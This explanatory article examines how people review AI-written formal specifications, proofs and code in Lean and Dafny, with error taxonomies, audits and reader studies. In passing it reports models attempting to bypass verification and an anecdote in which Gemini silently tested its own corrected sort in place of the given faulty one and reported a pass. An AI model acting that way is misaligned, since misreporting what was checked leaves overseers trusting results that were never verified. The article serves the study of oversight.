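# Human review of machine-generated formal specifications and code

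## What is left for a person to check?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as a precise description requires, with a computer checking every step of the proof. For most of its history the work was slow, because specialists had to write the description, the program and the proof themselves. Language models now write all three faster than people can read them. A computer can still check the proof, but that check doesn't cover whether the description matches what somebody wanted, so people still have to check that.

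A *specification* is a formal statement of what a program must do or what a theorem claims. An *implementation* is a program meant to meet a specification. A *proof* is a series of steps, each of which follows by a fixed rule from definitions, earlier steps or axioms (statements accepted without proof). A *proof assistant* is software in which people, and now AI systems, write definitions, statements and proofs. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are widely used proof assistants. Each has a *kernel*, a fairly small piece of code that accepts or rejects every proof.

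### How a machine checks a proof

Hardly anyone writes a formal proof out in full. In Lean and Rocq, the author gives commands called tactics ("argue by induction", "simplify both sides"), which assemble a proof term, a complete record of the argument in a plain core language. The kernel then checks that the term proves the statement. The Rocq manual calls this division the de Bruijn criterion. Everyone has to trust the kernel, so it stays small, while the tactics can be as complicated as their developers like. A buggy tactic may produce a bad proof term, but the kernel will reject it, and the Lean manual makes the same claim for Lean's tactics. *What is the kernel?* repeats Adam Chlipala's point that a reader can therefore ignore bugs in the search for a proof and rely on the checker. A language model is another way of searching, so a proof it reached by guesswork is still valid if the kernel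 accepts it.

Isabelle gets a similar guarantee in a different way. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) traces the method to Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF. Milner wanted the system to keep theorems without storing their proofs, so he made "theorem" a protected data type whose only starting values are axioms and whose only operations are the rules of inference. Type checking in the underlying programming language then ensures that every theorem came from the axioms by those rules.

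Dafny, a programming language with specifications built in, has no such kernel. The programmer writes a `requires` clause for what must hold before a piece of code runs and an `ensures` clause for what must hold afterwards, and the verifier works backwards from the second to the first. For a program s and a postcondition Q it computes the weakest precondition wp(s, Q), which *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) defines as the necessary and sufficient condition for s to finish in a state where Q holds. It then has to show that the stated precondition P is enough:

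P ⟹ wp(s, Q)

For the one-line program x := x + 1 with the postcondition x > 5, the weakest precondition is x + 1 > 5, or x > 4. If the `requires` clause is x ≥ 10, the obligation is "x ≥ 10 implies x > 4". Dafny passes obligations like this to an SMT solver, usually Z3, which automatically searches for values that would break the implication and reports when there are none. The programmer writes no proof for simple code, but generally has to supply an invariant for a loop, which is a property that stays true on every pass.

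This convenience requires reviewers to trust more software. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, note that neither Dafny's verifier nor its compiler has been proved correct, and that researchers have found soundness bugs in both. They built proved-correct versions of the two tools for a subset of the language that includes loops, arrays and recursive method calls. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, point out that the solver is also a massive system with a known history of bugs, whereas Lean has a small kernel. Amazon Web Services still chose Dafny when it rewrote its authorization engine, which runs a billion times a second. The choice between a kernel and a solver affects how much software a reviewer has to trust, but not whether the specification is right.

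### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose that somebody asks for a program to sort a list of numbers, and an AI system returns a specification, a program and a proof. The specification asks only that the output be in increasing order. In Lean the whole package could look like this:

```lean
def OrderedOnly (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ input, (f input).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def alwaysEmpty (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

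theorem alwaysEmpty_ok : OrderedOnly alwaysEmpty :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first definition requires that, for every input, each item of the output be no larger than any item after it. The second is a program that ignores its input and returns the empty list. The last two lines are a complete and valid proof that the program meets the specification, since an empty list has no two items that could be out of order. This old mistake also appears in a University of Washington lecture slide, *Another classic mis-specification*, which pairs the same order-only requirement with a program that overwrites an array of n items with the numbers 1 to n.

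What the specification lacks is a clause requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Lean has a relation for this, `Perm`, which holds when one list is a rearrangement of another. Sullivan, in *Specifications in Practice*, a set of course notes, defines a correct sort by the two clauses together, in effect:

```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
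  ∀ input, (f input).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f input).Perm input
```

Now the empty-list program fails. Given [3, 1, 2] it returns [], which is not a rearrangement of [3, 1, 2], so the claim that `alwaysEmpty` sorts is false and there is no proof for the kernel to accept. The proof needs a program that really sorts, and Sullivan uses insertion sort, which takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place in an already ordered list. The proof shows that inserting an item into an ordered list leaves it ordered, and that the result is a rearrangement of the old list plus the new item. Induction extends both facts to whole lists. The definition of correctness takes four lines of Lean, and a reader who trusts the kernel can skip the sixty or so lines that contain the program and its proof.

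The four need some care, though. A "same items" clause that ignores how often each item occurs is still too weak. F\*'s *Case Study*, a tutorial for another verification language, deliberately starts with such a clause and points out that it lets a sort keep only one copy of each repeated item. The University of Maryland's *Sorting*, a course text for Dafny, fixes this by requiring every value to occur equally often in the input and output. Plain-language explanations can also be wrong. According to Sullivan's notes, a program that returns the empty list would satisfy the rearrangement clause on its own, but this is true only when the input is also empty. A program that returns its input unchanged would be a correct example. The formal definition a few lines later in the notes is correct.

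Bubble sort and merge sort both meet even the repaired specification, as Zhao and colleagues observe, although bubble sort is far slower on long lists. They asked language models to write and verify 77 textbook algorithms, and had a second model judge whether each verified program used the requested algorithm. In Dafny, Google's Gemini-3 Flash passed the verifier on 55.8% of the problems and also passed the second model's check on 40.3%. Some of the difference came from attempts to bypass verification, and some from programs that met the specification with a simpler algorithm than the one requested. If speed matters to the person asking, the specification has to include a speed requirement or somebody has to look at the code.

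A specification that is too strong is more likely to be caught than one that is too weak. If the sorting specification had required *strictly* increasing order along with the same items, no output could have satisfied it for the input [2, 2], and the failure to find a proof would have exposed the error. Weakening a specification makes the proof easier, so a failed proof won't reveal that kind of mistake. In the extreme case, the statement is vacuous, meaning that it is true for a trivial reason, such as having assumptions that can never hold together. When the same AI system writes the statement and the proof, and success means getting the proof accepted, the errors that survive will probably tend to be ones that make the specification too weak.

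### The trusted base

The trusted base of a verified result is everything that must be correct for the result to mean what it appears to mean. A machine can check some parts of it more fully than others.

| Part | What a machine can check | What a person has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | Whether it matches a separately kept copy (a reference statement) | Whether it expresses the requirement |
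| Definitions | Whether they are well formed | Whether each one means what its name suggests |
| Axioms | Which ones the proof uses | Whether to accept any beyond the standard ones |
| Kernel or solver | Whether an independent checker agrees | Which checkers to rely on |
| Translators and compilers | Their correctness proofs, where these exist | Whether the formal model of the language fits the real one |
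| Hardware and surroundings | How they behave in tests | Which assumptions about them are reasonable |

The table omits the proof because the machine's verdict on it is enough once the listed items have been checked. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and describes four increasingly strict ways to check the first. The simplest is to look for a mark in the editor. The next prints every axiom the theorem depends on, so that a reader can see whether there are any besides Lean's three standard ones. The strictest runs the proof through the kernel or an independently written checker and compares its statement with a trusted copy. Each step removes some technical assumption, but all four methods still assume faithfulness, which means that the formal statement agrees in meaning with the informal requirement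 behind it. The kernel cannot check this because the informal requirement is usually a sentence in English or an idea in someone's head. Where there is doubt, the manual recommends examining the statement and every definition it refers to, especially any custom notation.

The soundness of the logic itself doesn't fit neatly in either column, because logicians assess it and an ordinary reviewer relies on their judgment.

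### Formal proof as a form of oversight

Researchers in AI safety use the term scalable oversight for methods that let people supervise systems whose output they could not check unaided. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, a post on a Stanford University site, argues that formal proof is such a method. Miranda's colleagues complain that models produce text faster than anyone can read it, so people skim it and trust it. Miranda replies that checking in mathematics has two parts, the statement and the proof, which can differ greatly in length. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages that few people could audit, but the theorem fits on one line: for n greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. If someone writes both in Lean, the kernel checks the proof, and a person has to confirm only that the statement, with its definitions and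 assumptions, expresses the theorem they meant.

Miranda concedes that autoformalization, the machine translation of informal mathematics or requirements into a formal language, remains difficult, and that someone with a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse off than someone with no proof. Shallow reading also remains a problem, since someone who does not understand the formal statement cannot confirm it. The post's central claim is that checking a translation is "dramatically cheaper" than checking a proof. This is plainly true for Fermat's Last Theorem, but the post offers no measurement for anything else, and the theorem is close to the best case because it is a famous statement about whole numbers that needs no new definitions. Miranda also suggests, without a worked example, that values and even love may be open to formalization, but the argument about theorems and programs does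 not depend on this. Zhao and colleagues arrive at the same division of labour for software. They warn of over-reliance on verified code and want human oversight to move from implementation details to the validity and completeness of specifications.

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the assumption that formal work is clean. It was written by people with long experience of writing formal proofs, who say they have written plenty of bad formal code themselves. Some of the problems it describes waste effort without misleading anyone. A definition can be correct but very awkward to prove things about, for instance if it goes through a list in the direction that the prover handles badly. The post also relays an account from a user of Aristotle, an automated prover, who set up a theorem in a needlessly difficult form.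 Aristotle did not restructure it and spent more than 24 hours on an almost hopeless proof.

Other kinds of sloppiness affect what the result means. The authors write that it is very common to define a concept wrongly and so make the proof trivial by accident. Their example is a translation of Python programs into Lean, with a proof that the translation preserves behaviour. The proof is nearly useless if it relies on an unstated assumption that every program terminates. A model may also verify something other than what it received. The authors gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty insertion sort and asked for a property-based test, which checks that a stated property holds on many generated inputs. Gemini rewrote the sort correctly, ran the test on its own version and reported a pass. This is one anecdote about an old model, and it involves a test rather than a proof,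 but the same substitution could happen wherever a model restates a program in a proof assistant before proving things about it. A correct proof about the restated program would not reveal the substitution.

Their last difficulty bears most directly on Miranda's claim about cost, and better models would not remove it. Whoever writes a specification must decide how many of the layers beneath the program to describe. A C program depends on a compiler and a particular chip, and a nuclear reactor's controller acts on a physical process. A specification that covers these has to describe them, and the description can grow until it is as hard to review as the code. Sometimes nobody knows the correct description. Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, exploited behaviour that people's models of the hardware had left out. The usual workaround is to leave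 the lower layers unspecified and prove that the program works however they behave. This gives a stronger theorem when it succeeds, but many requirements depend on particular facts about the compiler or the reactor, and a person then has to judge whether the assumed facts are reasonable. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the same problem as a series of gaps between the property someone cares about and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and physical reality.

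A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that much of the trouble disappears if people write their software in Lean from the start. Lean is a full programming language, so there would be no second version of the program to keep consistent with the first, and the compiler would be the only step between the verified program and the running one. Another commenter agreed that this would simplify things greatly but expected most AI-assisted programming to stay in Python and TypeScript. The specification in the sorting example would still need its second clause, even if the program were written in Lean.

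The LessWrong post is by a group working on verified program synthesis for AI security, who think progress will come mainly from better methods for eliciting specifications from people and validating them. They and Miranda agree that human attention should go to the specification. They disagree only about how little that leaves a person to check, which varies enormously between a one-line theorem about whole numbers and a reactor controller with a page of assumptions about temperature.

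## How do generated specifications go wrong, and do people notice?

A reviewer of a machine-written specification checks whether its formal meaning matches the original request. Most mismatches are small. A missing clause, a 3 in place of a 2 or a swapped symbol can make a theorem useless without making it look odd, and the kernel will still accept the proof.

### Six kinds of error

Suppose that the request is for a program that takes a whole number of at least 2 and returns one of its prime factors. A correct Lean specification could look like this:

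```lean
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  2 ≤ p ∧ ∀ d, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p

def FindsPrimeFactor (f : Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ n, 2 ≤ n → IsPrime (f n) ∧ f n ∣ n
```

The symbol `∣` means "divides". `IsPrime p` holds when p is at least 2 and has no divisors except 1 and itself. `FindsPrimeFactor f` holds when, for every n of at least 2, `f n` is prime and divides n. Each kind of error takes only one edit to produce.

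| Error | Edit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee too weak | Delete `∧ f n ∣ n` | A program that always returns 2 complies |
| Missing assumption | Delete `2 ≤ n →` | No program complies, because 1 has no prime factor |
| Contradictory assumption | Add `n < 2 →` after `2 ≤ n →` | Every program complies |
| Wrong constant | Change `2 ≤ n` to `3 ≤ n` | The program may return anything for 2 |
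| Changed quantifier | Change `∀ n` to `∃ n` | Every program complies, because n = 0 makes the condition `2 ≤ n` false |
| Misleading definition | Delete `2 ≤ p ∧` from `IsPrime` | A program that always returns 1 complies |

As in the sorting example, a failed proof would reveal only a specification that is too strict, which here is the one with the missing assumption. A correct program satisfies all the others, so their faults would go unnoticed until someone relied on one of those specifications to reject a wrong program.

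A weak guarantee and a wrong index can sit in the same line. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, give the example of a function that should return True when any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. Their example of a model's answer is a Python assertion, a condition that the computer checks while the program runs. With shorter names, it amounts to this:

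```python
assert not result or any(
    abs(a - b) < t for a in xs for b in xs if a != b)
```

The assertion checks nothing when the result is False, so a function that always returned False would pass. The condition `a != b` is meant to stop the code from comparing a number with itself, but it compares values when it should compare positions in the list. For the list [1.0, 1.0], the right answer is True, and the assertion rejects it. Methods with weak guarantees can also pass a verifier. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes incomplete postconditions in Dafny that failed tests even though some of the methods had passed the verifier.

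Contradictions seem to be less common. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), language models mostly struggled to write specifications that compiled and gave VeriFast, a verifier for C and Java programs, enough information. Only a small fraction of the specifications were logically inconsistent.

Swapping two quantifiers can do as much damage as replacing one. A matrix A is power-bounded if a single constant limits the size of all its powers: ∃ C, ∀ n, ‖Aⁿ‖ ≤ C. The swapped version (∀ n, ∃ C, ‖Aⁿ‖ ≤ C) allows a different constant for each power, so every matrix satisfies it. For example, the one-by-one matrix (2) is not power-bounded, because no single constant bounds its powers 2, 4, 8 and so on. It still satisfies the swapped version, because C can be set to the size of each power in turn.

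A bad definition is harder to spot because the main statement still reads correctly. A person who reads only `FindsPrimeFactor` sees the familiar name `IsPrime` and can't tell that its definition is faulty. The fault also affects every later theorem that uses the definition.

### An audit of three Lean projects

Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, measured how often statements go wrong when AI agents translate whole textbooks into Lean. In their own project, OpenMath, they ran an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on John Butcher's textbook on numerical methods for ordinary differential equations. They chose the subject because it is almost entirely absent from Mathlib, Lean's large, human-reviewed library of definitions and theorems, so the agent had to build much of the theory itself. The agent translated and proved 84 of the book's 175 statements,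 and translated another 12 without finishing the proofs. They also examined two projects released by other groups: RepoProver, which formalizes a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, and M2F, which mostly covers analysis.

The audit compared only the statements, not the proofs. For each item, a language model received the informal statement, any surrounding prose and the Lean statement, and judged whether each statement implied the other. If both implications held, the translation was faithful. If the Lean statement implied the informal one but not the reverse, it was stronger than necessary, which Meek and colleagues accept. If the Lean statement did not imply the informal one, they counted the translation as divergent. An extra assumption therefore counts against a translation, because the Lean theorem then covers fewer cases than the textbook's.

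They repeated the exercise using back-translation, which means translating a formal statement back into plain language to compare it with the original. One model saw only the Lean code and wrote an English version, and a model from a different family compared that version with the original.

| Project | Statements in the direct comparison | Divergent, direct comparison | Divergent, after back-translation |
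|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | 95 | 42% | 40% |
| M2F | 1,864 | 25% | 26% |
| RepoProver | 1,438 | 18% | 19% |

Lean had accepted nearly all of this material. Formalizers mark a missing proof with the word `sorry`, and they commonly treat a project with no such marks and no added axioms as a success. By that standard OpenMath was perfect, since Meek and colleagues counted none of either, yet the judge called 40 of its 95 statements divergent. (Their count of zero is hard to square with the 12 unfinished proofs that they mention elsewhere, but a dozen missing proofs would not explain 40 divergent statements.)

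A recurring fault in the divergent statements they inspected by hand was that they covered only part of what the textbook said. Butcher's Definition 312A introduces three related quantities through four equations, and the Lean version defines only one of them. Other statements added assumptions that are not in the book. The Lean form of Theorem 514A requires a bound on the size of a matrix, and that of Theorem 520B requires a matrix to be invertible. The most serious case mathematically was Theorem 550A, which concerns matrices of any size n. The agent proved seven separate theorems, one for each n from 1 to 7. All seven are true, but they leave the result unproved for larger n.

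Some differences from the textbook were not faults. The Lean version of Theorem 406C gives formulas for the constants C and D, which is more useful than the textbook's statement that suitable constants exist. The agent also dropped three assumptions from an identity in Theorem 523A because the algebra works without them.

To check these percentages, two members of the team who know Lean re-graded 20 of the OpenMath statements, ten that the judge had passed and ten it had flagged. They agreed with all ten passes and eight of the ten flags. If a fifth of all the judge's flags were wrong, the true divergence rate for OpenMath would be about 34% rather than 42%. But ten flagged statements are too few to settle the figure, and ten passes are too few to show that the judge rarely misses a divergence.

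Both disputed flags arose because the judge misinterpreted a Mathlib convention. In one, the Lean definition `PowerBounded M a` takes the bound M as an input. To express the textbook's idea, a user writes "there is an M such that `PowerBounded M a`". The judge treated M as an additional assumption.

The close match between the two columns of percentages is also a little misleading, because the methods often disagreed about individual statements. They gave the same verdict on 73% of the statements in OpenMath, 75% in M2F and 78% in RepoProver. Two judges flagging 18% and 19% of RepoProver's statements at random would agree about 70% of the time, so 78% is fairly modest agreement. The overall rates are probably roughly right, but a flag on any one statement is only a reason to check it.

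The audit behind the M2F figure mainly measured whether the system's English matched its Lean, because the informal text for 1,834 of its 1,864 statements was M2F's own description of its Lean code. It used the textbook for comparison in only the other 30 cases.

Meek and colleagues suggest that OpenMath did worse than RepoProver because Mathlib was less useful for its subject. This is plausible, but the projects also used different agents and books, and the audit can't separate these causes. The divergence rate also includes harmless divergences. Someone who needs only the one quantity that the agent defined under 312A loses nothing. The harm comes when someone relies on "Theorem 550A" for an eight-by-eight matrix because a project lists it as proved. Carefully prepared collections also contain errors, though apparently fewer, with 22 confirmed among the 300 test problems of *AuXSpec* (2026).

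### Do readers catch the errors?

The audit relied on language models and on two people who know Lean well. Researchers have also tested how well a wider range of people read specifications, mostly in temporal logic, which adds words for time to ordinary logic. In linear temporal logic (LTL), time is a sequence of states. "Always x" means x holds now and in every later state, and "eventually x" means x holds now or in some later state. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measurements and time windows, so G₍₀,₁₀₎(speed < 5) means the speed stays below 5 from time 0 to time 10. Engineers use both to specify how robots should behave.

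In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed such specifications to 62 adults. Most came from a general pool of volunteers, and 13 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Each participant learned the notation, answered practice questions with feedback and then judged 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification that limited the routes the blue player could take. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who never moved. Participants decided whether every permitted route would win, some permitted route could lose, or no route met the specification.

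Participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have yielded an average of 15 correct answers.

Participants mostly erred by accepting invalid specifications. They were right more than half the time when a specification was valid, but less than half the time when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it, although the question was about all routes. A reviewer would make the same mistake by trying the order-only sorting specification on a real sorting program and stopping once the program satisfied it.

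Unfamiliar symbols cannot explain all of this. Siu and colleagues showed each specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, which had no symbols to decode, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. The length and nesting of the specifications made no significant difference either, though all of them were short.

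People do much better when they only have to explain what a formula means. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked students and researchers to translate short LTL formulas into English. The error rates were 23% among 57 students on an applied logic course, 15% among 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 24% among 11 students from a later year of the course. When translating from English to LTL, the same groups made errors in 47%, 28% and 47% of their answers. But a reviewer also has to work out what a formula permits, as in the capture-the-flag task, and compare that with what somebody wanted.

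Many of the mistakes that Greenman and colleagues recorded belong to the groups in the table of errors above. Under one formula, if a red light is on, it must be on three steps later. The formula has no "always", so it applies only to the first state, but readers often supplied the missing word. This error is a changed quantifier, and a reader who supplies the "always" will not see that it's missing. Other participants put a correct condition at the wrong moment, which is an indexing error. About half of the 57 students thought that "red until green" could hold even if green never came on, although in LTL it requires green to come on at some point.

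The researchers also wrote specifications that were too weak. For "the red light is on in exactly one state", four of them wrote, in effect, "eventually the light is on, and after that it is always off". This formula allows the light to flash any number of times before it goes off for good. Greenman and colleagues began their project after a roboticist giving a short introduction to LTL at a research talk made a mistake that no one noticed, including audience members who knew LTL.

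### Python programmers and model-written conditions

The temporal logic studies used specifications devised by people. Kaufman and Murali tested 86 Python programmers on postconditions that language models had written as assertions, like the one about close numbers. Each participant saw ten short functions with their documentation and one assertion each, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly. They were to assume that the function itself was right. Participants recognized correct assertions 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, the latter about as often as if they had guessed. Their confidence averaged roughly 4 out of 5 in both cases.

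Some assertions came with a comment in English. The comments brought no overall improvement, although some were exact. Comments that left out a condition, added one or did both led to lower accuracy than exact comments. People were also more confident with these inexact comments than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99). In a further study, ten developers thought aloud, and they often compared the assertion with the documentation clause by clause. An assertion that mentions all the right things but relates them incorrectly would pass that check.

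The study's definition of "incorrect" limits how far its results apply to reviewing verified code. It counted an assertion as incorrect if the assertion rejected at least one right answer. In a proof assistant, such an assertion would usually block the proof of a correct program, which would help reveal the error. Weak assertions, which accept some wrong answers, could still count as correct. For a function that returns the sorted, distinct items common to two lists, the assertion labelled correct required only that every returned item be in both lists and that the output be sorted without repeats, so it accepts an empty output even when the lists share items.

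Kaufman and Murali asked how fully each assertion described the function. The ratings rose with the number of planted bugs the assertion could catch, but the correlation was only 0.18. They take this as a sign that developers can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones. That is statistically fair, but a correlation this weak would be little help to someone deciding whether a particular specification is strong enough. The assertions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, so current models may make fewer mistakes, or different ones.

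### Training and confidence

Training helped somewhat. In the capture-the-flag study, familiarity with formal methods correlated with the score at 0.28, and scores varied widely among people who knew the subject. The LTL researchers did better than the students at both reading and writing. Siu and colleagues also describe older work by Rick Vinter on Z, a specification language from the 1980s and 1990s. In that work, years of experience predicted accurate interpretation better than type of training did. Vinter's participants were trained computer scientists but still fell back on everyday habits of reasoning, especially when a specification referred to familiar real-world things.

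Reading specifications more actively did not clearly improve accuracy. In a follow-up by the same laboratory, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), 55 people each judged ten specifications from a similar game. Before calling a specification valid, two of the three groups had to draw three routes that met it and won, and before calling it invalid, they had to draw one that met it and lost. The computer told one of these two groups whether their routes met the specification. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the three groups did not differ significantly.

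This is weaker evidence against working through examples than it may appear. With 55 people in three groups, the experiment could only have detected a fairly large effect. Participants who received feedback could give up after three failed attempts and guess, and Hurley and colleagues marked these guesses as wrong, which would have lowered that group's score. The exercise is also limited because one losing route proves that a specification is invalid, but three winning routes don't prove that it's valid. The 65% doesn't show an improvement on the earlier 45%, because participants now chose between two answers instead of three.

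Participants in the capture-the-flag study were very slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to matter in practice. Those familiar with formal methods were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Together with the Python result, this means that a reviewer's feeling of having understood a specification is poor evidence that it is correct. A team would miss many of the errors if its second reviewer read only the parts that the first found doubtful.

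### From temporal logic to Lean

The exact percentages probably don't carry over to Lean or Dafny. Some of the mistakes depend on words such as "until" and "eventually", and Greenman and colleagues warn that another logic might have led to different mistakes. Lean has its own traps. For example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Most participants in the robot studies were also new to the notation, while a Lean reviewer would normally know the language and could run examples. Siu and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about performance in real work, where people know the system and have more to lose.

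But the test specifications were tiny, and everybody knew what winning the game meant. A generated Lean statement may depend on several layers of definitions, and the reviewer often has to work out the requirement as well as what the code means.

The tendency to approve is more likely to be general. It appeared with signal temporal logic and with Python assertions. Siu and colleagues found signs of it when they reanalysed the LTL data from Greenman's group, in which people had more trouble recognizing that a sequence of events broke a formula than that it satisfied one. They also note that Vinter saw it with Z. These notations have little in common, so the cause is probably how people check claims.

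Accuracy also depends on the task and the form of the specification, and can be higher than in the capture-the-flag game. In another study of Z that Siu and colleagues summarize, students on a specification course correctly interpreted symbols 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. *Program Structure Aware Precondition Generation* (2023) includes a small test of preconditions inferred by two automatic tools. Readers reasoned correctly about 88% of the time with one tool's preconditions, taking about 150 seconds, and about 80% of the time with the other's, taking about 205 seconds.

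Direct evidence about Lean and Dafny readers is scarce. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), 14 students solved Dafny problems with and without ChatGPT. All 14 passed with ChatGPT and five passed without it. ChatGPT seemed more useful for implementations than for specifications. But the students were writing and proving programs, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have noticed a faulty specification written by someone else.

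### When there is more to review

The participants in these experiments had a limited number of short items to read. Reviewers at work also have to cope with large amounts of material. The best measurements of how they cope come from studies of ordinary code, without formal specifications or proofs.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it becomes part of the code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90% of the requests had the company's AI label.

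Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half were still approved without comment. The share reviewed automatically rose from roughly 19% to 84%.

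Because there were three times as many requests, the lower shares still imply that the number with a human comment rose by about two thirds. The number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, while the number they approved without comment about doubled.

He et al. found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both are rough measures that can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They might not reveal a specification that is too weak for a long time, because nothing breaks until a program does something wrong that the specification allows. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other firms may see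 smaller changes.

Evidence from wider samples is mixed on whether reviewers neglect AI-written code more than other code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that other AI agents did much of the reviewing for the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that across 224 organizations, the review rate for AI-assisted requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for other requests, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. At He's company, AI-labelled requests were no less likely to get a human review than other requests by the same author in the same month, and they took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Review there seems to have become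 thinner because of the total volume of work, which affected everyone's code.

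## How much of a generated project must a person read?

Generated Lean projects can be far longer than anything people read in these studies. *AutoformBot* (2026) describes how thousands of AI agents translated 26 open-access textbooks into Lean, producing more than 45,000 declarations in 500,000 lines. A declaration is a named item in a Lean file, such as a definition, a theorem or an axiom. Nobody will read all of them, but a person who wants to rely on one theorem can read just its statement, the project's own definitions that the statement uses, the definitions that those use, and so on. These make up the theorem's review set, which a short program can compute.

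### Following the names

The program starts from the chosen theorem and looks up every name in its statement. Each name refers to another declaration, and the kind of declaration determines which names the program follows next.

| Kind of declaration | Names to follow |
|---|---|
| Theorem | Those in the statement, but not those in the proof |
| Definition | Those in the type and in the body |
| Inductive type | Those in its type and in the types of its constructors |
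| Axiom | Those in the statement |

An inductive type in Lean lists its constructors, the ways to build its members. If an inductive type for traffic-light colours omits amber, a theorem about "every colour" covers only red and green, so a reviewer has to read the constructors.

Write N(d) for the project's own declarations that the table reaches from d in one step. The review set of a theorem t is then

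R(t) = {t} ∪ ⋃ { R(d) : d ∈ N(t) }

If some definitions refer to one another in a circle, R(t) is the smallest set that contains t and contains N(d) for every d in the set. The search stops at names from Lean's standard library and Mathlib.

The table treats definitions and theorems differently because a definition's meaning depends on its body, while a theorem's meaning is in its statement. The type of `IsPrime` is `Nat → Prop`, a property of natural numbers. "Is even" has the same type, so only the body makes `IsPrime` about primes. A theorem's proof shows only that the statement holds, and the kernel has already checked it. If the proof uses a lemma that has a misleading name or states less than its author intended, the lemma is still true as stated and the step that uses it is still valid, so the main theorem's meaning doesn't change. Axioms are an exception. A proof that uses an extra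 axiom is only as trustworthy as that axiom, so a reviewer needs a separate list of them.

Some definitions depend on theorems. For example, someone can prove that an object with a certain property exists and then use the axiom of choice to define one such object. The review set must then include the theorem's statement, since it describes the object, but not its proof, because Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal.

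*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same set in a tool that tracks which statements people have reviewed. In its running example, `clamp lo hi x` moves a number x into the interval from lo to hi, and `score x` clamps x to the interval from 0 to 100. A theorem states that `score x` is never negative. The theorem doesn't mention `clamp`, but `clamp` is in its review set because `score` uses it. Swapping two operations inside `clamp` changes its value on empty intervals, so that `clamp 5 0 7` goes from 5 to 0, but every proof still compiles. The tool follows the names and sends the theorem about `score` back to a reviewer, who can approve it again because the interval from 0 to 100 isn't empty.

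Searching a file's text does not reliably find these names, because Lean expands notation and fills in details the author left out. Che and colleagues work from the expanded version. They cite a change to Mathlib in which someone edited the line above a definition from `open Classical in` to `open scoped Classical in`. The definition's text stayed the same, but Lean now filled in a different procedure for deciding an if-then-else condition. The statements of 26 theorems use that definition, and comparing their text would have shown no change in any of them. None of the theorems became misleading, because the old and new versions of the definition are provably equal.

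### Two is prime

OathTech's *lean-tcb* runs inside Lean and computes which declarations a person must review. Its worked example proves that two is prime, using its own definitions of divisibility and primality. `myDvd a b` holds when b is a multiple of a, and `myPrime n` holds when n is at least 2 and no d from 2 to n − 1 divides n in the sense of `myDvd`. The theorem, `two_is_prime`, states `myPrime 2`. The tool follows the statement to `myPrime`, and the body of `myPrime` to `myDvd`. It reports three of the project's four declarations (75%) for review, and another 36 dependencies in Lean's library. The example's source code contains only three declarations, so the fourth is presumably a helper that Lean generated for the proof.

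A person needs to read the two definitions because the theorem can still be proved when one of them is wrong. For example, without the condition that n is at least 2, 1 would be prime under `myPrime`, and `two_is_prime` would still have a valid proof.

A second command shows why a definition is in the set by printing the chain of names that leads to it. Authors can also mark the definitions they expect in the set, and the tool warns them when another appears. This could help when an agent keeps editing a project after somebody has reviewed it.

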